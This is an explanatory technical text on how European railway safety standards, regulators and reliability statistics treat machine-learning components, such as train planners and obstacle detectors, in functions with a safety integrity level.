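The computers that failed in Wales and Hong Kong ran ordinary programs, for which the European software standard has detailed rules. The current edition, EN 50716, also addresses learned software, mainly by advising against it in any function with a SIL. The advice consists of one row in Table A.3, a binding list of techniques for software architecture, and a two-page explanation in Annex C.3, which is only guidance.

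### What "not recommended" requires

CENELEC grades 19 techniques in Table A.3, including these five:

| Technique | Basic integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Backward recovery (returning to a saved earlier state after a fault) | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |
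| Safety bag (a separate computer that keeps the main one from unsafe actions) | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended |
| Diverse programming (several different programs for the same task) | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Defensive programming (code that checks for abnormal data and behaviour) | No recommendation | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

"Not recommended" is weaker than a ban. A developer may use machine learning even in a SIL 4 function, but must give the reasons in the software quality assurance plan or in a document that the plan refers to.

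Using machine learning also changes the assessor's task. Table A.3 comes with approved combinations of techniques. If a developer uses one of them, the assessor must accept it and checks only whether the developer applied it correctly. No approved combination includes machine learning, so the assessor has to judge the developer's reasons for using it and may reject them.

Röhrig (2025), in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, describes what those reasons would have to cover. Röhrig works for TÜV Rheinland InterTraffic, an assessment company that took part in a German research project on driverless regional trains. The justification must be specific to the application and show that the chosen measures are effective enough for the required SIL. No ready-made set of measures exists for any SIL. A developer can borrow from guidance for other industries, but has to prove each measure's effectiveness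 separately. Röhrig also warns that explaining the departure from Table A.3 would not be enough, because many other requirements would remain unmet.

A traffic management system might well receive the grade of basic integrity. At that grade, the developer needs no such justification, and EN 50716 requires no assessment of the software.

### Other requirements a trained model would miss

To comply with EN 50716, a developer must show that the software satisfies every requirement for its integrity level. The standard's definition of software includes data, so the rules also apply to a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

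Traceability is the hardest requirement to meet. Developers must be able to trace each requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it, then to the code and the tests. This is mandatory at SIL 3 and SIL 4 and highly recommended at SIL 1 and SIL 2. A reviewer can find the lines in an interlocking program that lock every sub route when a route is set, but in a network with a million weights, most weights influence most decisions and none corresponds to a particular requirement.

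Test specifications must list the inputs and the expected outputs, but a planner often has several acceptable outputs for the same input, whether or not it uses learning. The tester could instead specify a property that every output must have, such as no overlapping paths. This works well for checking feasibility, but specifying what makes one passing order more sensible than another is much harder.

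At SIL 3 and SIL 4, the approved ways to check a software component combine tests, a measure of how much of the code the tests cover, and either formal proof or static analysis, which examines a program without running it. A trained network can be tested, but the other methods are hard to apply to it in their usual form.

The software that trains the network also has to meet requirements, and it falls in the strictest of three classes of development tool because it produces part of the final product. From SIL 1 upwards, the developer needs evidence either that the tool's output meets its specification or that someone will detect any failures in it. Nobody can specify what an individual weight should be, so the developer would have to rely on detection. Röhrig notes that users cannot fully check the results of many such tools.

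EN 50716 does allow parts that nobody can trace if the developer demonstrates that they have no bearing on the safety or integrity of the system. For learned agents that propose train plans, the developer must show that something else prevents the hazard whatever the agents propose.

Another rule determines how separate that protection must be. When components of different integrity levels form one piece of software, all of them must meet the highest level unless the developer can show that the lower ones cannot interfere with the higher ones. If learned agents and a SIL-rated merge step shared a computer, the developer would have to show that the agents cannot overwrite the merge step's data or use so much processor time that the merge step misses its deadline, for example by sending thousands of hypotheses at once.

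### The reasons in Annex C.3

CENELEC's case against machine learning starts from how developers establish confidence in software under EN 50716. They break the system's requirements down into software requirements, then into an architecture and components, and verify each step. With machine learning, engineers write the model's structure and the training program in the ordinary way, but the model's behaviour comes from the data rather than from requirements broken down step by step.

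The annex lists four challenges that CENELEC is not yet confident anyone can solve, either with existing techniques or with those under development.

The training data must contain enough cases that a situation they do not represent is sufficiently unlikely to occur on the railway. This is demanding because the number of possible situations grows quickly. If each of 40 trains can have one of ten different delays, there are 10⁴⁰ combinations, even before counting track closures or equipment failures.

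SafeCap can cover every state of an interlocking program because it reasons about a limited number of written updates. A trained network has no such updates, so its developers depend much more on examples. Adding examples does not help if they all leave out the same type of situation. If no bridge in the simulator has a weight limit, the agents will not learn to respect one, however many scenarios they train on.

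CENELEC argues that nobody knows what tests of trained software have covered, because nobody can see or analyse its structure. In an ordinary program, a tester can check whether the tests have run every line and taken every branch. But a typical neural network performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a few tests may run all its code and reveal almost nothing about its behaviour. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that the international guidance on artificial intelligence and functional safety also describes code coverage as unsuitable for such models.

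CENELEC adds that static analysis cannot make up for this. That claim is too strong, because researchers can now prove some limited properties of neural networks, including resistance to small changes in the input.

**Validation.** Machine learning is attractive mainly because a model can handle cases that nobody specified in advance, but this also makes it hard to establish whether the model has learned the right function. Suppose that nearly all trains with high delay costs in the training scenarios enter from the west. An agent might learn to favour trains from the west, and it would do well in any test with the same pattern. The mistake would appear only when a train with a high delay cost came from the east.

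A model learns statistical correlations, which need not reflect causes. A tiny change to an image can therefore make a model misclassify the object in it. A planner that works with positions and delays could have a similar weakness. For example, a change of a few metres in a train's reported position might reverse a passing order for no good reason.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe certificates against this problem. For a model *f* and an input *x*, a certificate *c* guarantees that

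‖δ‖ < *c* → *f*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x*).

Any change δ smaller than *c* therefore leaves the output the same. One way to guarantee this is to build a network whose output can change only at a limited rate as its input changes. In an invented example, a network scores two passing orders, and the difference between the scores can change by at most 0.02 per metre of error in a train's position. If one order leads by 0.6, an error of less than 0.6 / 0.02 = 30 metres cannot reverse the choice.

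A certificate shows that a decision is stable, but a stable decision can still be wrong. For example, an agent that has learned to favour trains from the west may do so with a very large margin. Each certificate also covers only one input, whereas an interlocking proof covers every state in the model.

CENELEC's reasons are strongest for tasks such as recognising obstacles, where nobody can write a complete specification. The annex also describes machine learning as valuable where truth tables and Boolean logic cannot fully express the requirements. In plan merging, however, engineers can already use logic to state the rule against overlapping paths, so they do not need learning to check it. Learning is more useful for choosing a good plan from the feasible ones, which also affects safety less.

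### The draft amendment of April 2026

In April 2026, CENELEC sent a draft amendment on artificial intelligence to its national members for comment. The amendment was meant to clear up misunderstandings about the existing advice without changing any technical requirement. CENELEC considered it too early to relax the advice, because standards for verifying machine learning in safety-critical systems were still immature.

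The draft clarifies that Table A.3 applies to the architecture of functions that run in the finished system, and not directly to development tools or the production of source code and application data. Under this reading, a developer could use a language model to help write an ordinary merge program without departing from the table. The program would still need traceability, tests and reviews. A network that merges plans while trains are running would remain "not recommended" from SIL 1 upwards.

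The 2023 text requires developers to treat as software any tool that contributes to the system's functions in operation, so the advice would apply to a planner even if its developers called it a tool.

Most of the new material concerns using artificial intelligence to develop software, including to draft requirements, generate tests and compare results. It discusses how to check the output and how to keep the roles on a project independent, which could be difficult if the same model writes both a program and its tests. Some tools run in the cloud and change without notice, so the draft advises developers to record the versions of models and data and consider keeping local copies. Otherwise, it may be impossible to reproduce the software years later.

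The rewritten annex keeps all four challenges but omits the 2023 statement that only industries without strict software verification had integrated machine learning into their products and processes.

Members had until 26 June 2026 to respond. Serbia's standards institute lists no step after the close of its national vote on 5 June, and Lithuania's standards body recorded no comments in its public enquiry. iTeh's catalogue lists the amendment as unpublished, with a publication date of 25 April 2027. The 2023 text remains in force until CENELEC publishes the amendment. Even if members approve the draft unchanged, the grades in Table A.3 will stay the same.

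### Four kinds of non-determinism

Annex C.3 covers learning, but a controller can also be hard to certify just because its output varies. Table A.3 has no entry for randomised algorithms or time-limited optimisers. Both cause problems under other requirements, and engineers have remedies for most of those problems.

| Source of variation | What it mainly breaks | Known remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised choice | Repeatable tests | Record the random sequence, or prove the property for every sequence |
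| Time-limited solving | Repeatable tests and voting | Limit the number of steps instead of the time, and check the result |
| Arithmetic or timing | Voting between identical computers | Fix the order of inputs and calculations |
| Learned behaviour | Traceability and change control | Freeze and retest each version, and put safety functions outside the model |

#### Randomised choice

The random choice of neighbours on the Italian line conflicts with the requirement for repeatable tests, but this is easy to fix. Computers usually generate "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. If the software records the seed, a tester can repeat any run exactly, including one that went wrong in service.

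Repeatable tests are not necessarily thorough. Suppose a certain traffic situation leads to a bad plan with one seed in 10,000. A tester who tries 1,000 random seeds will miss the problem with probability (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%.

A proof can avoid this difficulty. A group of trains on the Italian line changes its plan only after full consensus. If the current plan has no overlaps, the paths of neighbouring trains are therefore guaranteed not to overlap after the negotiation, whichever neighbours the trains consulted. The random choices affect which plan the trains adopt, but not this guarantee. The proof does not cover trains that are not neighbours, so the merge step needs its own check.

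#### Time-limited solving

An optimiser with a time limit may return a different plan if the computer is briefly busy with another task. This makes tests hard to repeat. It also undermines voting, because two healthy computers can stop at different points.

Engineers can limit how many steps the optimiser takes instead of how long it runs. It then stops at the same point in every run, provided the rest of the calculation is also deterministic. The limit has to suit the slowest computer under the heaviest load, so faster computers will finish early.

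Another remedy is to let one computer search for a plan and have the others check it. The computers then vote on whether the plan is acceptable, a question with only one correct answer, instead of each having to find the same plan. EN 50716 recommends a related technique for SIL 1 to SIL 4, the recovery block, in which software tests a result and tries an alternative if the test fails. For a merge step, the alternative could be the current plan, which must also pass the test because it may have become unworkable since the last round.

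#### Differences between identical computers

Computers round most fractions, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. This tiny difference can decide between two plans with equal costs. If several processors share the work and add up the costs in whatever order they finish, two identical computers may choose different plans. The same can happen if messages from the trains reach the two computers in different orders.

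A voting system would treat this disagreement as a fault and shut out a healthy computer. If two computers disagreed once in 10,000 decisions, with a merge every five minutes (288 a day), this would happen about every 35 days. It would not directly reduce safety, but trains might stop without good reason, and staff might get used to ignoring the alarm.

For a quantity such as speed, a voter can ignore small differences, such as that between 79.9 and 80.1 km/h. It cannot do this with passing orders, because there is nothing halfway between "A first" and "D first". Before they start, the computers need to agree on the inputs and their sequence. They can then use whole numbers or a fixed order of calculation, and settle ties with a fixed rule, such as choosing the lower train number.

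#### Learned behaviour

A network whose weights and arithmetic are fixed can be fully deterministic, so testers can repeat their tests and identical computers can vote on its output. It still fails the traceability requirement, because repeating a decision does not show which requirement the decision fulfils. Determinism is therefore not enough to make a network certifiable, and a proof of the negotiation rule does not require it.

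The variation comes from retraining. If engineers retrain an agent to respect a new weight limit on a bridge, the training can change parameters throughout its neural network, and the agent may start to behave differently at a junction 40 km away. EN 50716 requires an impact analysis for every change, which must state what the project has to verify, validate and assess again. A change to an ordinary program may require this work on only two components, but after retraining a neural network, engineers usually have no sound basis for excluding anything.

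Developers can restore control over versions by freezing each one, storing it with its training data and training software, and repeating the full set of tests after each retraining. This does not restore traceability, so the usual solution is to keep the safety function outside the model. The safety bag in Table A.3 works this way. It runs on an independent computer, to a different specification, and its only purpose is to ensure that the main computer's actions are safe, though not necessarily correct.

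EN 50716 sets no lower standard of proof for a safety bag's software when the bag carries a safety function. The safety bag's developers must show that it recognises every unsafe action in time, and its specification must include the relevant hazards.

### International guidance and the EU AI Act

Developers who need to justify machine learning can turn to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that imposes no requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) presents it as guidance on functional safety and artificial intelligence. According to the contents listed by Standards Australia, the report analyses which software techniques in IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, apply to artificial intelligence. Its worked examples come from cars and robotics.

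The report divides a learned system into three stages: data acquisition, knowledge induction and output generation. For a train agent, these would be collecting traffic scenarios, training on them, and proposing plans. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues say the guidance recommends safeguards in the architecture, robust training methods and monitoring during operation. The guidance would help a developer organise the evidence, but it would not establish that a particular network had reached SIL 4.

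A successor that contains requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still under development according to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues (2026). Slides from a safety event (ISA, 2024) describe it as a step towards a European standard that companies could use to show compliance with EU law. Developers who start a project now cannot rely on that planned standard.

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, classifies artificial intelligence by risk. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page from Ireland's railway regulator, the CRR, safety components in regulated transport systems are high-risk. A learned merge step that railways relied on to prevent accidents would probably count as high-risk. It is less clear whether a planner would count if the interlocking would refuse all of its dangerous requests.

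The Act applies differently to main-line and urban railways. UNIFE (2025), the association of European rail suppliers, explains that main-line railways come under Article 2(2), which leaves detailed requirements to railway legislation. Metros and other urban railways have the same kinds of safety functions, but Article 2(2) does not cover them because they fall outside the European specifications for main lines. A learned planner on the line from Segrate to Ospitaletto could therefore face a different procedure from one on the Copenhagen Metro. UNIFE wants main-line and urban railways to be treated the same way.

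UNIFE also objects that the Act's definition of artificial intelligence is broad enough to include control systems based on written rules. If UNIFE is right, the Act might also apply to the optimiser on the Italian line, although nothing in it is learned. UNIFE represents companies that would have to pay for compliance. In July 2025 it asked for a 24-month pause in applying the Act because the necessary standards were late.

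As adopted in 2024, the Act set most of its rules to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk systems that form part of regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, with August 2028 as the latest start date for regulated products, so the original dates are not a safe basis for planning a project. These dates matter less for main-line signalling, where the detailed obligations are to come through railway legislation.

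### The British regulator's plan

Britain has chosen not to write separate safety rules for artificial intelligence on the railway. In Office of Rail and Road's *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026), published on 29 May, the regulator says it will apply existing law to regulated activities that use the technology. Companies must manage the risks within their ordinary safety management systems. The plan responds to a request from three government ministers in January 2026 and contains six actions, four of which could affect the approval of a learned planner:

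| Action | Target |
|---|---|
| Publish a digital safety strategy and a chapter on the risks of digital systems | July–September 2026 |
| Update guidance on how railway safety law and the common safety method apply to artificial intelligence | October–December 2026 |
| Report on the use of artificial intelligence in the authorisation of trains and infrastructure | January–March 2027 |
| Report on new regulatory methods, possibly including supervised trials known as sandboxes | January–March 2027 |

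The other two concern the regulator's own data analysis and public access to data.

The updated guidance is the most relevant to a merge step. A review of the existing safety regulations found that few people in the industry knew which standards and guidance existed. Better guidance could clarify who must do what, but the plan includes no method for showing that a trained model meets a SIL. It also does not change Table A.3, because the regulator does not write the standard that contains it.

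The report on authorisation will consider whether applicants could use artificial intelligence to produce evidence of compliance, and whether assessment bodies could use it to evaluate that evidence. This could save time on large safety cases. It could also weaken the independence of the assessment if both sides used the same model, because they might then overlook the same error.

The Office of Rail and Road plans to learn from industry trials that include automated timetabling and network operations. Both tasks are close to the work of a traffic management system, so the trials could provide early evidence on how a railway supervises a learned planner.

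## A proposal to count learned errors as random failures

EN 50716 leaves developers to find their own justification for using a learned component in a function with a safety integrity level (SIL). In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband, of the signalling manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the assessment company TÜV Rheinland, suggest basing this justification on an error rate. They accept that a trained model will sometimes be wrong, estimate how often, and count that rate toward the limit on dangerous random failures, which normally covers only hardware.

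In the earlier example of an interlocking, the THR for a false proceed signal was 4.6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the hardware could use all of it. If a learned component used half of this rate, the hardware could fail only half as often. The developer would also have to show that the learned component makes fewer than one dangerous error in about 50,000 years.

### A trained model as a fitted curve

Braband and Schäbe compare training to fitting a straight line through a set of points. They use four data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. The sets have almost identical averages, spreads and fitted lines. In the first, the points scatter evenly around the line. In the second, they follow a curve. In the third, one stray point tilts the line, and in the fourth, a single distant point determines its slope. All four lines score equally on the usual measures of fit, although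 only the first describes its data well.

A neural network could score well on tests and still be wrong in the same ways. The developer therefore has to show that the type of model suits the problem, that the training data represent real operation, and that the system can detect unusual inputs. One misclassified training example may represent a whole region of similar inputs, so counting errors in the training data is not enough. The assessor would need access to the model itself. Braband and Schäbe recommend restricting the types of model to keep this analysis manageable.

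A network with fixed weights gives the same wrong answer whenever it receives the same input, which fits the definition of a systematic failure. The proposal counts these errors as random because the traffic that produces the inputs varies. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, had already applied this reasoning to ordinary software. If errors are rare and independent, and random events trigger them in a pattern that does not change over time, failures arrive at a constant average rate, as hardware failures often do.

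This argument shows that a constant rate can exist, but not that anyone can measure it. EN 50129 leaves software errors out of the calculation because their rate is hard to measure, and training a component does not remove that difficulty. The proposal does at least include the learned component's errors in the total, where an assessor can question the figure.

### The two-class example

Braband and Schäbe illustrate the method with a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single measured number. In an invented railway version, the number is a sensor reading, "left" means that a track section is occupied, and "right" means that it is clear. The readings for each class follow a bell curve, with a mean *m* and a spread σ. The system reports the section as clear if the reading is above a threshold *z*. The probability that it reports an occupied section as clear is

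α = 1 − Φ((*z* − *m*) / σ),

where *m* and σ describe the readings for occupied sections, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

The system learns *m* and σ from examples, so both are uncertain. Braband and Schäbe replace each with a pessimistic limit that has a small probability γ of being too optimistic. Since either limit could be wrong, the probability counted against the budget is α + 2γ.

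At SIL 1, a function that acts only on demand may fail in up to one in ten demands. Braband and Schäbe give half of this to the hardware and half to the learned classifier:

0.05 = α + 2γ, for example with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

The smaller the sample, the higher the threshold has to be. Suppose the estimated mean is 0 for occupied sections and 4 for clear ones, and both have a spread of 1. If these values were exact, a threshold of 1.96 would meet the target. If they come from 5,000 readings of occupied sections, the threshold has to rise to about 2.04, and with only 50 readings, to about 2.85. A threshold of 2.85 keeps the dangerous error within the target, but the system would then report about 12% of clear sections as occupied, compared with 2.5% at 2.04.

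The method is much harder to apply at SIL 4, where the limit for hardware and classifier together is one failure in 10,000 demands. If α had to be 0.000025, 5,000 readings would probably include none from the relevant tail of the curve, so the result would depend almost entirely on assuming that the readings follow a bell curve that far from the mean. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes that the developer knows the true type of distribution.

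### The research challenge

They therefore pose a slightly more realistic problem to other researchers. A developer has a set of points on a plane, each labelled with one of two classes. The developer can obtain more points, within limits, and may use any learning method, but knows nothing about the process that generated the points. The decision has a given SIL. They ask which assumptions would allow the developer to write a safety argument that meets a recognised standard, and how anyone could check those assumptions in practice.

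The main difficulty is that a small region of one class could lie between the points, surrounded by the other class, and the classifier would get every input there wrong. If one in 10,000 future inputs falls in that region, a random sample of 10,000 points will miss it about 37% of the time.

Braband and Schäbe argue that if nobody can solve this problem under assumptions that can be checked, at least some types of learned model are unsuitable for safety functions. Until someone solves it, they see two ways to avoid the full assessment. The learned system can have a task without safety consequences, or a simpler conventional system with the necessary SIL can check its decisions and block the dangerous ones.

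### How many hours without a failure

Braband and Schäbe also consider a shortcut, which is to operate the system for long enough to show that it rarely fails. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). This falls to 5% when

λ*T* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.

This is the origin of the 3/*T* limit used earlier. The table applies it to the highest rate in each SIL band.

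| SIL | Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours | Years on one control area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 |

Demonstrating the lowest rate in each band would take ten times as long. A single dangerous failure during the test would raise the test time required for SIL 4 to about 54,000 years.

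The 2020 paper gives 3 × 10⁸ hours for SIL 4, as in the table, but 3 × 10⁶ hours for SIL 1. The SIL 4 figure is based on the highest rate in its band, while the SIL 1 figure is based on the lowest. Calculated consistently, the two figures would differ by a factor of 1,000, not 100. In 2015 Schäbe and Braband gave 300,000 hours for SIL 1, which agrees with the table, so the 2020 figure for SIL 1 is probably a mistake. It does not affect their conclusion that such records are hard to accumulate.

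The experiment on the Italian line covered about 165 hours of traffic, if its 1,974 calls represent one round every five minutes. If no merged plan was dangerous in that time, that would show only that the rate was below about one dangerous plan per 55 hours. The experiment did not include a check for dangerous plans, so it does not support even that claim. A test for SIL 4 would need to be almost two million times as long.

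### Testing faster than real time

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), made the classic case against such tests in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would on average take 114 years to appear.

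Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that make decisions slowly but can be tested quickly. A flight control computer may process ten inputs a second, which leaves little room to test it faster than real time. A merge step that runs every five minutes makes 12 decisions an hour. To demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, it would need to make about 3.6 billion decisions without a dangerous failure. If a simulator could run and check each decision in a tenth of a second, 1,000 computers would finish in about four days. If each decision took 49 seconds, the average for a full round on the Italian line, the same computers would need more than five years.

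Computing time is therefore a smaller obstacle for a merge step than the figure of 34,000 years suggests. But the result would apply only to the simulated railway. If the simulator has no weight limits on bridges, testing billions of decisions will not reveal plans that violate them. The test also needs a program that recognises dangerous plans automatically, and that program could omit the same limits.

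### New conditions and new versions

A test record is useful only if future operation resembles the past. Schäbe and Braband use the Ariane rockets as an example. Ariane 5 reused a navigation subsystem from Ariane 4, which flew 116 missions between 1988 and 2003 and never lost one because of that subsystem. On its first flight, in 1996, Ariane 5 accelerated faster horizontally than Ariane 4 had, one value became too large for the software to convert, and the main and backup computers crashed. More flights of Ariane 4 would not have revealed the problem. A new timetable or a new type of train could similarly expose failures in learned agents that earlier operation had not revealed.

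Schäbe and Braband also require complete records of operating hours and failures, and say that a component with a corrected error usually has to count as a different component. Each retraining of a learned agent therefore resets its operating hours to zero. An operator that ran an agent in 100 similar control areas and retrained it every month would collect about 73,000 hours per version, a quarter of what SIL 1 requires.

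Butler and Finelli tested whether a developer could avoid this by extrapolating from a series of improving versions. They used data from an experiment in which programmers removed errors from a program one at a time. The trend implied that the programmers would have to remove 23 errors to reach the target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines the debugging record of a command and control system, in which the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total test time rose almost twelvefold. Errors that cause frequent failures appear early, and the ones that remain are harder to find and contribute less to the failure rate.

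Both examples assume that corrections help. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a correction can also introduce a new error, with no limit on how much worse it makes the system. The same is true of retraining.

### Why agreement does not multiply error rates

If three agents each approve a dangerous plan in one decision out of 1,000, the chance that all three approve the same one is one in a billion only if their errors are independent. That is unlikely for agents trained in the same simulator.

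Suppose each agent errs with probability *p*, and a share *s* of its errors comes from a weakness that all the agents have, so that they all err together. The remaining errors are independent. The probability that all *n* agents are wrong in the same decision is then approximately

*sp* + ((1 − *s*)*p*)ⁿ.

The table uses *p* = 0.001 and *s* = 10%.

| Agents that must agree | All wrong, if errors are independent | All wrong, if 10% of errors are shared |
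|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 10⁻³⁰ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ |

If agents share 10% of their errors, adding a second agent reduces the error rate by a factor of ten, but adding eight more barely reduces it further. At 12 decisions an hour, three such agents would all be wrong at once about every five weeks, compared with about once in 9,500 years if their errors were independent.

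Experiments with ordinary software support this concern. Butler and Finelli describe one by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 separately written versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Separate teams, or agents trained on separate data, may therefore make the same mistakes.

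It is also very hard to show that shared errors are rare. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so the joint failure rate would be about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour if the versions failed independently. If the real rate were 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, there would most likely still be no joint failure in a test lasting 100 years.

### What prior evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini calculated what an observer with no other knowledge should expect from a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure. The probability that it will survive another *t* hours is

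*t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is therefore only 50%. A stronger claim has to rest mainly on what the observer believed before the test. Evidence about the development method doesn't add much. If a method has succeeded in all ten earlier projects, the same kind of reasoning gives only an 11/12 probability that it will succeed in the next.

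Conservative Bayesian inference is an attempt to use prior evidence without exaggerating it. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which an assessor can rarely justify. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask only for a confidence θ that the rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε, and a lower limit on what is technically possible. They then find the most pessimistic set of beliefs that fits these statements. With no failures in *T* hours, the confidence that the rate is below a required value *p* is at least approximately

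θe^(−ε*T*) / (θe^(−ε*T*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*pT*)).

Zhao and colleagues apply this to self-driving cars. The standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

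The same formula gives the following test times for a railway function on one control area, with a goal 100 times stricter than the required rate.

| Prior confidence in the goal | SIL 1 (10⁻⁵ per hour) | SIL 4 (10⁻⁸ per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 years | 8,600 years |
| 10% | 59 years | 59,000 years |
| Standard calculation, no prior belief | 34 years | 34,000 years |

At SIL 1, ten control areas could produce the evidence in less than a year if the prior confidence is justified. SIL 4 remains out of reach in real operation. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence on a simple safety subsystem without learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. In that case, the learned component contributes little to the argument.

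The method can carry some evidence over to a new version. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99% confident that the retrained version is no worse. The new version needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% confident, it needs 170 million, more than the original did, because the assessor no longer has the 90% confidence in the engineering goal that they started with.

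Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by intervening without need. They found that a log that records only the number of failures can make the monitor look better than a log that also records their type. If the assessor assumes a minimum only for the total failure rate, the assumption allows that a good monitor might fail in only one of the two ways. A single failure of the other type then reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no further testing can restore it. If the log omits the type, confidence appears recoverable after the same failure. If the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type, confidence can recover with either kind of log. The log for a merge step should therefore distinguish dangerous plans that the step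 accepted from safe plans that it rejected.

### Error rates for learned railway functions

Later research on learned railway functions has mostly concerned obstacle detection for driverless trains. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska set a limit of 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour for slow freight trains and concluded that a single learned detector could not meet it. Their design has three modules, each with two channels. One channel uses a neural network, and the other preferably uses conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels does. They calculated that the complete system could meet the limit, provided that the modules and channels fail independently, and they required a statistical test of independence between the channels.

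To estimate the network's own errors, Gleirscher and colleagues divide the images it recognises as obstacles into classes. They draw random obstacle images from a large database until every class has appeared. With 100 equally common classes, this would take about 520 images on average. If many images fit no class, the developers retrain the network and start again. This takes less testing than waiting for individual errors, but it will miss any kind of obstacle that is absent from the database.

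Aviation researchers have also derived a learned component's error budget from a hazard analysis. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) sets a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ on the probability that a taxiing aircraft's system fails to detect a particular sign. The system examines several images of each sign, so the error rate for individual images can be higher. For example, if the system examined five images, it might fail only when it missed the sign in all of them. If those misses were independent, it could miss the sign in 18% of images and still meet the limit. But fog would affect all five images, so independence would again be doubtful.

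Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, report that studies of driverless trains have reached partly conflicting results on the appropriate target for a learned function. One study assigned selected driving functions levels from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. The German research project safe.trAIn considered a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate.

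These targets use different units, and converting between them depends on how often trains meet obstacles. If a train meets one every 10,000 hours, a detector with a 1% chance of missing it has a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, in the SIL 1 band. If the train meets one every million hours, the same detector has a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, in the SIL 3 band. Thomas and Conrad list obstacle frequency among the questions still under discussion.

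Another question is whether to use human drivers as the standard. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) cites accident data from one European region in which drivers could avoid only about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and 12% in all conditions. The common assumption that a driver makes one error in 1,000 hours would set a more demanding target for a learned detector.

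Tagiew and Balaji published 711 measurements of how quickly drivers noticed objects in a simulator, partly to help regulators set a target. The cleaned data do not include how many objects drivers missed, so they cannot yet provide an error rate to compare with a learned system's.

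## The independent assessment of a learned obstacle detector

The German research project safe.trAIn, which adopted the 1% target for missed obstacles, ran from January 2022 to March 2025. Its engineers wrote an example safety case around that target for a learned obstacle detector on a driverless regional train, and assessors from Germany's TÜV companies examined it. The assessors found the detector too weak for use and the safety case unconvincing in many places, but they considered the method behind the safety case promising.

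### The detector and its target

Driverless metros have run for more than ten years, but only on closed lines. On an open regional line, people, fallen trees and landslides can block the track, and the driver has to watch for them. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* (Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß), the final report from Siemens Mobility, states that conventional automation cannot detect these obstacles well enough, so the project used neural networks.

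The project had sixteen partners and funding from the German economics ministry. Siemens AG led it, and Siemens Mobility designed the detector's architecture. The other partners included Fraunhofer research institutes, two universities, several software companies, the standards bodies DIN and VDE, and the assessment companies TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD and TÜV SÜD.

The detector had to recognise people on the track and objects large enough to endanger the train. It worked in four steps:

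1. A neural network marks the pixels in the camera image that show the train's own track.
2. Other networks look for people and large objects.
3. A fusion program combines the results from cameras and lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, into one model of the surroundings, and follows each object over time.
4. The system checks where each object is. It only watches an object far from the track, prepares to react to one close by, and reacts at once if the object is in the train's path.

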